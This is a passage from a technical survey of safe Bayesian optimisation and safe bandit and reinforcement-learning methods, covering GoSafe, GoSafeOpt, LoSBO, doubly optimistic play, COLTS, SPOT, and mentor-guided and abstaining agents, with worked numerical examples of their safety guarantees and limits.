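GoSafe keeps SafeOpt's safety guarantee, and it finds the best safe policy to within ε if that policy never takes the robot to the edge of the largest map the learner can build. The learner cannot find a policy that is safe but passes through states with no known backup, because it would stop that policy every time. GoSafe also needs more knowledge than SafeOpt. Its safety functions depend on the starting state as well as the policy, so the learner needs a norm bound for these larger functions and a second Lipschitz constant, for changes of state. The seed policy must be safe with some margin, and the learner must be able to observe the state while the robot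 is running.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances by turning a horizontal arm. The learner tuned two controller gains and had to keep both the pole and the arm within 90 degrees of their central positions. It spent 20 experiments on the first stage and 100 on the second. In the third stage it had to interrupt most runs, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than the best in the first, without dropping the pole at any stage.

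Expected improvement with constraints (EIC) avoids settings that are likely to fail but doesn't rule them out. In two runs compared with GoSafe, EIC found a controller similar to GoSafe's after only 28 and 18 experiments, but 10 and 7 of them failed. EIC used a setting that made it explore faster, so the numbers of experiments aren't directly comparable. Still, GoSafe clearly needed many extra experiments to avoid failures, and its controller was only slightly better than SafeOpt's.

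### Backup policies from states already visited

GoSafe's second stage requires a grid over policies and states together, which is impractical for all but the simplest machines. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) remove that stage in *GoSafeOpt*. They assume that what happens next depends only on the current state and policy, so a policy that is safe for a whole run is also safe when started from any state along the way. Each safe run therefore provides a backup policy for all the states it passes through, without extra experiments.

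While the learner tries an uncertified policy, it compares the current state x with the stored pairs of a policy a′ and a state x′. It lets the run continue only if at least one pair satisfies

ℓ(a′) ≥ Lₓ · (‖x − x′‖ + Ξ)

for every constraint. Here ℓ(a′) is the lower bound on the safety value of a′, Lₓ is the Lipschitz constant for changes of state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements.

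Suppose the state is the position of a robot's hand, and a stored policy is certain to keep the hand at least 10 cm from a wall. With Lₓ = 1 and Ξ = 2 cm, the run may continue while the hand is within 8 cm of a state stored for that policy. By the next measurement the hand can be at most 10 cm from that stored state, and the backup policy can still keep it from hitting the wall. If Lₓ is 2, the hand must stay within 3 cm of the stored state. A learner that wrongly used Lₓ = 1 would let the hand move up to 8 cm from the stored state, where the backup policy might no longer prevent a collision.

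The constraint must also concern the worst moment of a run. A limit on total energy use doesn't qualify, because switching policies can't restore energy the robot has already used. As with GoSafe, the learner finds the best safe policy only if its searches eventually certify a set of policies from which it can reach that policy.

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. In a simulated reaching task with six state variables and two controller parameters, a grid search showed two separate safe regions. GoSafeOpt found the second region and came within 0.007 of the best value on the grid, while SafeOpt barely improved on its starting controller. GoSafeOpt's average safety over 20 runs of 200 iterations was 99.9%, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The failures occurred while GoSafeOpt was running SafeOpt's procedure in a region, so switching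 to backup policies didn't cause them. SafeOpt might have failed in the same way if it had started in the other region.

In a second simulated task, path following, GoSafeOpt and EIC performed about equally well, but EIC averaged more than 15 unsafe trials and GoSafeOpt had none.

On the real arm, GoSafeOpt tuned three gains while the hand followed a path near a wall. The gains started at 60% of the manufacturer's values and could go up to 120%. In three runs of 50 experiments each, there were no collisions, and GoSafeOpt found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt that uses a particle swarm. Two of the three gains ended at the upper limit, and the controller followed the path more closely than the manufacturer's. Even if the 150 experiments were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. Sukhija and colleagues also couldn't show that this task has separate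 safe regions, so the improvement doesn't prove that the learner crossed an unsafe gap.

They used a simulator to find ranges for the kernel settings, the interval width and the switching rule's distances, then adjusted most of them in careful experiments on the arm. They acknowledge that the theorems' assumptions are hard to verify in practice.

### Why the safety proof needs a norm bound

The proofs for SafeOpt, GoSafe and GoSafeOpt all use an upper bound B on the norm of the unknown function f. A calculation without noise shows why. Suppose the learner has exact readings at some points, and let μ be the Gaussian process's mean function and s its standard deviation at an untried point x. Among all functions that fit the readings and have a norm of at most B, the possible values at x are

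μ(x) ± s · √(B² − ‖μ‖²).

With a single reading of 2, a prior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between the two points, μ(x) is 1.8, s is about 0.44 and ‖μ‖ is 2. The value at x then lies between about 0.8 and 2.8 if B = 3, and between about −2.5 and 6.1 if B = 10. Without a bound, it could be any number. If h = 0, a learner that uses B = 3 is allowed to try x, but one that uses B = 10 with the same data is not.

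More data can't replace the bound on the norm. The reading of 2 shows that the norm is at least 2, but a function with a norm of 1,000 can fit that reading and any finite number of others, and still drop sharply between them.

The bound must therefore come from prior knowledge. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. An engineer may know that a machine responds smoothly to a change of settings but still not know whether B should be 5 or 50. Trial runs can't settle this, because they would have to be safe too. The 2025 method by Brogat-Motte and colleagues still needs such bounds.

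### When the bound is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong bound on 100 artificial functions, each with a norm of exactly 10. They ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times per function. One version used the common shortcut of setting β to 2. The others used an easily computed formula for β that has a proof but requires B. The last column gives the value of the recommended action on a scale from 0% (the safety threshold) to 100% (the function's maximum).

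| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

Averaged over functions, the learner with B = 2.5 broke the constraint in 0.9% of runs, within the 1% that its settings allowed. But the theorem's 1% limit applies to every function that satisfies its assumptions, and on one of these functions the rate was 13.4%. The average can therefore mislead a user, who has only one function and doesn't know in advance whether it has a high rate.

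Choosing a very large B is safe, but it can stop the learner altogether. Even when B was set to the correct norm, almost a third of the runs never got started, and when it was set to twice the norm, more than two thirds never did. Fiedler and colleagues add that it is hard to judge which values of B are cautious, because nobody has a good sense of its usual size.

The kernel can also be wrong. If its length scale (the distance over which values stay strongly correlated) is too long, distant readings look more informative than they are. In an experiment where the length scale was four times too long, the learner still violated the safety constraint, even though it used the formula that has a proof.

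### Safety from a slope and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative is LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization). It still uses a Gaussian process to decide which certified action to try next, but not to decide which actions are safe. After a reading y at x, it certifies every action x′ for which

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where L is the Lipschitz constant, d is the distance and E is the largest possible noise. The true value at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L · d(x, x′) on the way to x′. With h = 0, L = 1, E = 0.2 and a reading of 1.5, the learner can certify everything within a distance of 1.3.

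This argument uses no probabilities, so if the seed is safe and L and E are large enough, the learner never violates the constraint. Errors in the kernel or β can make the search less efficient but not less safe, and the engineer may adjust the kernel and β during the run.

Noise can push the reading for a safe action below h if the action's value is close to h, and that low reading might trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore suggest setting E to twice the noise limit, so that even the readings for newly certified actions stay at or above h.

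In the experiment with 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to get started in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%, higher than any version of SafeOpt. No theorem guarantees this performance. SafeOpt's exploration proof doesn't carry over to LoSBO, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they didn't come across any.

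LoSBO still expands from a seed in steps that L permits, so in the eight-point example it would stop at the same place as SafeOpt. SGP-UCB can certify actions across such a gap only because it relies on the kernel to predict the values on the other side.

A variant called LoS-GP-UCB makes the method practical with more variables. Each reading certifies a ball of actions with radius (y − E − h)/L, and the certified set is the union of these balls and the seed set. The learner can search each ball separately with an ordinary optimiser, so it doesn't need a grid over all actions.

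### Are the new constants easier to know?

A Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret than a norm bound because it limits the function's slope. In a 2025 summary of this work for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. The original version of SafeOpt already required a Lipschitz constant, so LoSBO removes one constant, the norm bound B, and requires a strict limit on the noise instead.

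But data can't provide an upper bound on L any more than on B. The function may be steeper between two tested points than anywhere the learner has measured, and any measurements used to estimate L must also be safe. In the simulations, the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%. They also drew the noise from a known range of ±0.01. LoSBO therefore had no violations because the conditions of its proof were met, which doesn't show how often a real user would choose L correctly. The advantage of L over B is that an engineer can at least reason about its size and compare it with what is known of the machine.

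The noise limit is realistic for a sensor with guaranteed accuracy but not for normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit. SafeOpt's newer confidence intervals can handle normally distributed noise.

LoSBO also fails for a clinic that records only whether each patient was harmed. Suppose the safety value of a dose is the probability that it does no harm, the safety threshold is h = 0.7, and a reading y is 1 for an unharmed patient and 0 for a harmed one. A dose that harms almost everyone still occasionally gives a reading of 1, so the noise bound E must be close to 1. Then y − E is never much above 0, and the learner can't certify any new dose. Averaging over 400 patients reduces the likely error but not the largest possible one, so the clinic would have to accept a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

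## Giving up the known safe action and counting violations, 2021 to 2026

A clinic that doesn't know a safe dose can't promise to keep every patient within the limit, because its first choice may be unsafe. It can still promise that the total harm stays small or that unsafe choices become rare, and researchers have proved several such guarantees since 2021. The value of each guarantee depends on how it measures harm.

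### Adding up violations

One measure is the net violation, the amount by which the total cost exceeds the total allowance:

Net violation = max(0, Σₜ (c(aₜ) − τ)).

Safe rounds reduce this sum, so they can cancel unsafe ones. To prevent that, researchers count only the excess in each round:

Total violation = Σₜ max(0, c(aₜ) − τ).

Suppose one treatment has a reward of 0.5 and harms nobody, and another has a reward of 1 and harms everybody. The limit on the probability of harm is τ = 0.3, and there are 1,000 patients. If the clinic gives the harmful treatment to 300 of them, the net violation is 300 · 0.7 − 700 · 0.3 = 0. The total violation is 300 · 0.7 = 210, because the safe treatments don't offset the harmful ones.

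Regret has the same problem. In this example the clinic earns 650, but the best safe treatment would have earned 500, so the ordinary regret is −150. Papers that use the total violation therefore often count only the rounds in which the learner earned less than the best safe action would have when they compute regret.

A third measure is the number of unsafe rounds, regardless of the size of each violation. A treatment that harms 31% of patients therefore counts as much as one that harms all of them.

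### What a safe policy buys

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), Liu, Zhou and colleagues solve the same problem with and without a known safe policy. The learner faces K episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions. The expected total cost of each episode must be at most τ.

OptPess-LP knows a safe policy and its cost c₀ < τ. Like DOPE, it plays this policy until it has enough data to choose others safely. With high probability, no episode breaks the constraint. The regret is of order

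H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c₀),

ignoring logarithms and terms that don't grow with K.

OptPess-PrimalDual is given the cost c₀ of some policy, but not the policy itself. It subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward, and raises the penalty whenever the estimated cost of episode k exceeds τ − εₖ. This threshold is slightly below the limit τ, and εₖ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. The method's regret is of the same order as OptPess-LP's, and its net violation stays below a constant however many episodes there are. The violation could grow with √K in the earlier methods that Liu and colleagues list for unknown transitions.

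Knowing a safe policy therefore doesn't improve the order of the regret here, but it lets the learner stay safe in every episode. A guarantee of "zero" or "bounded" violation is weaker because it covers only the net violation. In the proof, the margins εₖ add up to about √K and cancel estimation errors of the same order, so cautious episodes can make up for unsafe ones. If 1,000 early episodes exceed the limit by 1 and 10,000 later ones stay 0.1 below it, the net violation is zero, but the total violation is 1,000.

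The constant can also be enormous. It is roughly proportional to the number of episodes before εₖ falls below half the safety gap (τ − c₀). With ten states, five actions, ten steps, a gap of 1 and a failure probability of 5%, the formula for εₖ gives about 210 billion episodes. For gaps of up to 1, the bound on how long OptPess-LP plays its safe policy is of the same order, ignoring logarithms. During this initial period, OptPess-LP repeats a policy known to be safe, while the other algorithm may try unsafe ones.

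### Optimism about safety as well as reward

If the arms of a bandit are unrelated, a learner with a stage-wise constraint can never leave its known safe arm. In *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) let the learner try the other arms and limit how often it plays unsafe ones. Their method, doubly optimistic play, first plays every arm once. It then repeatedly plays the arm with the highest plausible reward among those whose lowest plausible cost is at most the limit τ.

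Take three arms, with τ = 0.3:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Cost | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

B is the best safe arm and C is unsafe. For simplicity, every reading in this example equals the true value, and the margin of error after n plays is 0.3/√n. The learner plays each arm once in rounds 1 to 3. The next table shows each arm's lowest plausible cost, then its highest plausible reward.

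| Round | A | B | C | Arm played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.90 | C |
| 5 | 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.80 | 0.34, 0.81 | B |
| 6 | 0, 0.75 | 0.04, 0.71 | 0.34, 0.81 | A |

In round 4, C might still be safe and has the highest plausible reward, so the learner plays it. The second reading raises C's lowest plausible cost to 0.34, which rules it out in round 5 even though its plausible reward is still the highest. The learner plays B instead, which lowers B's plausible reward enough that the learner plays A in round 6. The total violation after six rounds is 0.5, from playing C twice.

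A pessimistic learner with the same data could not have played any arm in round 4, because even A, whose true cost was 0.1, could plausibly have had a cost of 0.4.

The method works because each play of an unsafe arm adds evidence that the arm is unsafe. In the actual algorithm, the margins also widen slowly over time, so the learner occasionally returns to an arm it has ruled out. Ignoring lower-order terms, the expected number of times it plays an unsafe arm with cost c is at most

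log T / d(c, τ), where d(c, τ) = c · log(c/τ) + (1 − c) · log((1 − c)/(1 − τ)).

For C, this is about 68 plays in 10,000 rounds and 103 in a million. If an unsafe arm also has a lower reward than the best safe arm, the learner can rule it out on either ground, and the bound depends on whichever is quicker. Chen and colleagues show that, over long runs, any algorithm that performs well on all such problems must play a bad arm at least half as often as their bound allows.

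For an arm with a cost of 0.31, the formula gives about 39,000 plays, which is no useful limit in a run of 10,000 rounds. But even if the learner played that arm in every round, the total violation would be only 100. Chen and colleagues therefore score each round by the shortfall in reward or the excess cost, whichever is larger. With K arms and T rounds, the total is at most of order √(KT log T), however small the differences between the arms.

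They also ran simulations based on a trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The trial had five doses, including zero, with infection rates between 16% and 29.3%. With a limit of 21%, the 75 mg dose was the best safe one, and the 25 mg and 300 mg doses were unsafe. For 50,000 simulated patients, the main term of the bound allows about 880 unsafe treatments, and the algorithms stayed well below that. But a real trial of this kind would enrol far fewer patients, so the early, uninformed choices would make up a much larger share of the total.

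In another simulation, doubly optimistic play chose an unsafe arm about 550 times in 50,000 rounds. Pacchiano and colleagues' OPB did so at least 8,000 times, although it was given a safe arm in advance. Counting unsafe choices favours doubly optimistic play, because OPB limits only the expected cost of a random draw and so can still draw unsafe arms.

### When the edge of the safe set is unknown

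Later that year, *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) extended the method to linear bandits. The safe set is a polytope, a region with flat sides, and the learner doesn't know where some of the sides are. Since the reward is linear, the best action lies at a corner.

Their algorithm, DOSLB, chooses actions by the same rule. Its regret grows only as log² T, while its total violation grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. Methods that start from a known safe action have no violations, but their regret is of order √T.

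Chen and colleagues prove that for every learner, there is a problem in which either the regret or the total violation is at least of order √T, even if every corner except the optimal one is clearly worse or clearly unsafe. This is because T noisy readings can locate a corner only to within about 1/√T. A pessimistic learner stops short of the corner and loses reward, while a doubly optimistic one overshoots and violates the constraint.

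Most of the overshooting is slight. Suppose the learner exceeds the limit by 1/√t in round t. After 10,000 rounds, the total violation is about 199. If the clinic tolerates an excess of 0.05 in each round and counts only the amount above that, the total is about 19 and stops growing after round 400. DOSLB similarly guarantees that, for any fixed tolerance ε > 0, the total violation beyond ε grows no faster than log² T.

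### Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling

Doubly optimistic play is hard to compute in linear problems because the set of actions that could plausibly be safe is usually not convex. With nine dimensions and nine unknown constraints, the standard workaround would require solving about 3.6 trillion optimisation problems per round. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) avoids this by adding random noise to the estimated rewards and constraints and treating the result as true. If the known limits on the actions are also linear, the learner then only has to solve an ordinary linear program.

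The noise must often make the best safe action look both better and safer than it is, which is difficult if the noise is independent for each constraint. If each of nine constraints had an independent 50% chance of becoming loose enough, all nine would do so in only one draw out of 512. Gangrade and Saligrama therefore add a single random vector to the reward estimate and subtract the same vector from every cost estimate. A draw that makes the best action look more rewarding then also makes it look safer on every constraint.

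The method, COLTS, has three variants:

- **S-COLTS** knows a safe action. It solves the noisy program and then moves the solution back towards the safe action until it is certain to be safe.
- **E-COLTS** doesn't know a safe action, but its theorem assumes that some action satisfies every constraint with room to spare. It plays the solution of the noisy program directly and spends some rounds on forced exploration.
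- **R-COLTS** assumes only that some safe action exists. It draws the noise many times in each round and plays the solution with the highest apparent reward.

The table compares them with DOSS, a doubly optimistic method. In the table, d is the number of dimensions, Γ is an action's safety gap, and Δ is how much less reward the action gives than the best safe action. The bounds leave out logarithms and terms that don't grow with T.

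| Method | Regret | Total violation | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-COLTS | (1 + Δ/Γ) · √(d³T), for the known safe action | 0 | one linear program |
| E-COLTS | (1 + Δ/Γ) · √(d³T), for the action with the lowest Δ/Γ | √(d³T) | one linear program |
| R-COLTS | √(d³T) | √(d³T) | order log t linear programs |
| DOSS | d√T | d√T | NP-hard |

For a safe action with Δ = 0.5 and Γ = 0.05, the factor in S-COLTS's regret bound is 11. R-COLTS avoids this factor by accepting violations. The bounds for all three variants are worse than those for LC-LUCB and DOSS by a factor of √d. According to Gangrade and Saligrama, the bounds for every known efficient linear bandit algorithm have this extra √d.

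E-COLTS also has a term that doesn't grow with T but is proportional to 1/Γ⁴, so halving the gap multiplies it by 16. R-COLTS has no such term. With a failure probability of 5%, R-COLTS must solve about 90 linear programs in round 10,000 for its theorem to hold, which is much more work than solving one but easily manageable.

Gangrade and Saligrama compared S-COLTS with the older Safe-LTS on a problem with nine dimensions and nine constraints, in 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. Neither method violated a constraint. S-COLTS had slightly lower regret and was about five times faster, taking 19 minutes for all the runs instead of 97.

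They tested E-COLTS without its forced exploration, which is the same as R-COLTS with a single draw. Its median regret was about 600, but its total violation was much larger, at roughly 3,300. This is an average excess of about 0.07 per round, or a quarter of the 0.27 limit. Extra draws reduced the regret considerably and increased the violation slightly.

Two choices limit what this experiment can show. The noise was about a tenth as large as the theorem requires. Doing nothing was also always safe, so the learner never faced a noisy program without a solution, which is the situation that forced exploration and repeated draws are meant to handle.

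The variants differ more when conditions change from round to round, such as when each patient has a different medical history. S-COLTS then needs an action that is safe for every patient, which Gangrade and Saligrama consider unrealistic. R-COLTS doesn't need such an action, so they say its guarantee carries over with only minor changes to the proof.

### When the threshold is unknown too

All these methods are given the safety threshold, but a self-driving car on unfamiliar roads may have to learn it as well. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, the learner gets a noisy reading of each threshold at every step, along with the reward and a safety score. The expected total safety score of an episode must be at least as high as the threshold.

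The algorithm, SPOT, estimates each threshold from the most recent episodes, always using the same share of the total so far. If the share is one half, it uses the last 500 of 1,000 episodes and the last 5,000 of 10,000. It then adds a margin of error to get a pessimistic estimate, or subtracts the margin to get an optimistic one. A weighted average of the two estimates gives intermediate levels of caution.

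The margins shrink slowly. With ten states, five actions, ten steps, one constraint, 10,000 episodes and a failure probability of 5%, the margin for a state-action pair at a given step is about 86/√n after n visits. Even if that pair came up at that step in every episode and SPOT used all the data, the final margin would still be about 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 10.

SPOT's regret and violation are both of order √K over K episodes, whether it is pessimistic or optimistic about the threshold. The pessimistic version isn't safe in every episode, because it is still optimistic about the safety scores. The paper measures net violation, so safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones. According to the paper's review of earlier work, Ghosh and others had already proved in 2024 that a learner can keep both the regret and a stricter measure of violation to order √K when the thresholds are known and there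 are finitely many states.

The paper describes thresholds that change over time, but its theorem on the estimates compares those estimates with a single fixed average. It therefore doesn't show that SPOT can track a threshold that keeps changing.

### When a bounded violation is acceptable

In their paper on linear bandits, Chen and colleagues give two arguments for tolerating small violations. First, harm often increases gradually, so a patient whose liver score falls slightly more than the limit allows is hardly worse off, and engineers already build safety factors into their limits. Second, the constraint limits only the average harm, and a dose that harms 31% of patients is hardly worse than one that harms 30%.

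Both arguments depend on each violation being small, and a bound on the total doesn't guarantee that. A total violation of 200 could mean 20,000 patients on a dose that harms 31% of them, or about 286 patients on a dose that harms everyone. Both cases add 200 expected injuries beyond the 30% limit, but in the second they are concentrated among a few hundred people. A tolerance such as ε doesn't rule this out, since the early violations can be large.

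Bounded violation is easiest to accept when the harm is mild and temporary, such as nausea or a confusing web page, and no possible action could cause anything much worse. Allowing it is unsuitable when harm is irreversible, because the proofs assume that the learner can use what it learns from a violation in later rounds.

### What the learner must still assume

A learner without a known safe action still needs most of the other prior knowledge. In the linear methods, the rewards and costs must be linear, and the learner must know bounds on the unknown vectors and the noise and get a reading of every cost after each action.

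A safe action must also exist. The theorems for OptPess-PrimalDual, E-COLTS and SPOT further require an action or policy that satisfies the constraints with some slack, and for OptPess-PrimalDual the learner must know the size of the slack. Chen and colleagues suggest ensuring that their bandit problem has a safe arm by adding one with no reward and no risk, such as a placebo, but a clinic that can do this already has a known safe action.

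Testing whether a safe action exists is itself costly. *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) considers K unrelated arms of which at most one is safe. If the safe arm has a safety gap of Γ, any test with an error probability of at most δ ≤ 1/4 needs, on some such problem, an expected number of rounds of at least

(1 − 2δ)³ · K / (79Γ²).

With ten arms, δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.01, this is about 920 rounds. Since the learner doesn't know which arm might be safe, it has to spend many of these rounds on unsafe arms.

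## Safety from a mentor, from abstaining or from structure, 2024 to 2026

A bound on total violation is of little use if the first violation kills someone. A learner that faces irreversible harm and starts without a known safe set needs another source of safety. Since 2024, researchers have given it a mentor to ask, let it decline to act, or assumed that a dose of zero does no harm. All these methods still need prior knowledge, but they differ in who has to supply it and when.

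### Surviving the whole run

In the 2024 model by Plaut and colleagues, an agent sees an input in every round, such as a patient's test results. It then either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe for input x in round t, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole run is therefore the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is

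Regret = Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ),

where m(x) is the mentor's action for input x and yₜ is the agent's action.

Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Most regret bounds only guarantee that the average loss per round shrinks to zero, which isn't enough here because an average risk of 1/√T per round still adds up to √T over the run.

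The agent never observes a payoff, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It also can never start over.

The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it is weak when the mentor is unsafe. Suppose the mentor's choices carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, the mentor has only about a 0.005% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so even an agent that fails in the first round has almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

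### When the agent asks

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation:

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Doing what the mentor did for a similar patient is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do for the current patient.

The agent runs a version of Hedge, a standard algorithm that gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. In each round, the agent draws a policy according to the weights, and that policy proposes an action. The agent then finds the earlier input most similar to the current one among those for which the mentor chose that action. If even this input is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks in some rounds at random, to keep the weights up to date.

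Suppose the input is a patient's blood pressure and the agent must ask the mentor if the distance exceeds 5. The mentor has prescribed the standard dose at 120 and a reduced dose at 150. For a new patient at 123, the agent may give the standard dose, because 123 is only 3 away from 120. If the policy it has drawn selects the reduced dose, the agent must ask, because 123 is 27 away from 150. In the first round there are no earlier inputs, so the agent always asks.

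A 2025 version of the algorithm shows how the total risk can shrink. The table uses one-dimensional inputs and ignores constants and logarithms.

| | T = 10,000 | T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Distance beyond which the agent asks | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Questions asked at random | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rounds with a different action from the mentor's | 10 | 100 |
| Added risk in each of those rounds, at most | 0.01 · L | 0.0001 · L |
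| Total added risk | 0.1 · L | 0.01 · L |

The agent makes more mistakes in the longer run than in the shorter one, but each matters much less. It also asks at random in only 1% of rounds, compared with 10% in the shorter run. The added risk is lower in the longer run because an agent that expects more rounds is stricter from the start, not because the risk falls during a run.

### When asking is not enough

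Without further assumptions, the agent must either keep asking the mentor or face near-certain catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

An example with L = 1 shows why. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the section's edges to 0.005% in the middle. The mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it picks the wrong action about 450,000 times. At an average risk of 0.0025% each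 time, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

Plaut and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Rules such as "operate if the tumour is larger than a certain size" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule operates on the smaller of two tumours but not on the larger. The class in the example has a VC dimension of 10,000, one for each section, and this number grows with T in the proof.

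If the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are not too concentrated in any one region, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question approach zero. If an adversary may choose every input, the theorem requires the Littlestone dimension to be finite, a stricter condition that even the class of simple size rules does not meet.

### One attempt in a world with traps

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the method to Markov decision processes in which the agent also seeks reward, some moves are irreversible and the agent has only one attempt. The number of states may be infinite, so the agent can't ask about each one.

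They measure regret by comparing the mentor and the agent, each run separately from the same starting state. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven has a regret of T − 1. Some earlier definitions compare the two only in the states that the agent reaches. By that standard, an agent in Hell is doing as well as possible, because its actions there make no difference.

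The proof converts one learning problem into another in three steps:

1. It starts with an algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's action and sees the right answer after every round. If the algorithm sees the answer in only about k randomly chosen rounds, its bound on mistakes for k rounds grows by a factor of T/k.
2. The agent follows this algorithm in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. This keeps the total added risk of catastrophe small.
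3. The same agent then acts in the Markov decision process without any changes. Its regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on the total added risk.

The last step works because this agent never sees payoffs. Its behaviour therefore can't depend on them, and the bound from step 2 holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Some of these functions describe the probability of moving to particular states, so the agent must reach almost the same states as the mentor, with almost the same probabilities. This rules out avoiding disaster by doing nothing useful. If the bound is 0.01 and each round's reward is at most 1, the agent loses at most about 1% of T.

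With n features per state, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms and other factors. For a million rounds, this is about 32,000 with one feature, 178,000 with three and 534,000 with ten. With ten features, the logarithm alone pushes the regret bound above a million, the largest possible loss, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Its rates are slow, and it has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The choice of features also matters. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that compares only their sizes could wrongly apply the answer for one to the other. The agent must also observe the full state and know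 a class of policies that includes the mentor's.

### What the mentor replaces

Plaut and colleagues (2024) compare their agent with learners from Liu and colleagues and from Stradi and others (2024). Those learners know a strictly safe policy, are reset after each episode and observe the safety costs. Plaut and colleagues write that their own agent "has no prior knowledge", is never reset and never observes payoffs.

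The contrast holds for resets and payoffs, but the claim about prior knowledge is too strong, because the agent knows a class that contains the mentor's policy, can tell which inputs are similar and has someone reliable to ask. Asking is a known safe action, available in every round, and the first-round argument shows that the agent needs such an action.

A mentor can still be easier to provide than a safe action for every state. SLUCB-QVI needs a rule that covers all the states it might enter, whereas a mentor only has to judge the situations that come up. The agent doesn't need a safety gap either, because the mentor's answer directly reveals a safe action, however different that action is from earlier ones.

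In return, the mentor has to be available in time to help. A driver cannot help if the car asks one second before a collision. The agent also learns only to match the mentor. According to the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, a 2019 method by Kosoy can approach the best possible reward even with a suboptimal mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But that method assumes finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment.

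### Declining to act

A mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. Liaw and Plaut consider an agent that has no mentor but can abstain in any round. If it doesn't abstain, it commits, which means it follows a pretrained policy. Abstaining gives a reward of 0, while committing gives an expected reward that is at most 1 but has no lower bound.

The agent knows that the trained policy works well for one typical input, represented by the zero vector. Inputs further from zero are less familiar. The expected reward for committing is L-Lipschitz, so for an input x it can't fall below −L · ‖x‖.

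The agent treats all inputs within a distance of log T from zero as a trusted region and abstains outside it. It divides the trusted region into small cubes and keeps an average of the rewards it has received in each one. It stops committing in a cube once

average reward + margin of error + L√n · w < 0,

where n is the number of features and w is the width of the cubes. The last term allows for differences in reward within the cube.

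Inside the trusted region, this rule is optimistic, because the agent commits until the data show that committing is harmful. For example, with 1,000 rounds, one feature, L = 1 and noise with standard deviation 1, the agent commits about 36 times in a cube where committing loses 1 on average before it stops, if the unspecified constant in the margin is taken as 1. The method therefore limits harm, like the bounded-violation methods, but does not satisfy a stage-wise constraint.

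For independent inputs from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (log T)^(n+1) + T · Pr(‖x‖ ≥ log T),

where σ measures the noise. The second term is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. Both terms grow more slowly than T, but the second may do so only slightly if unfamiliar inputs are common.

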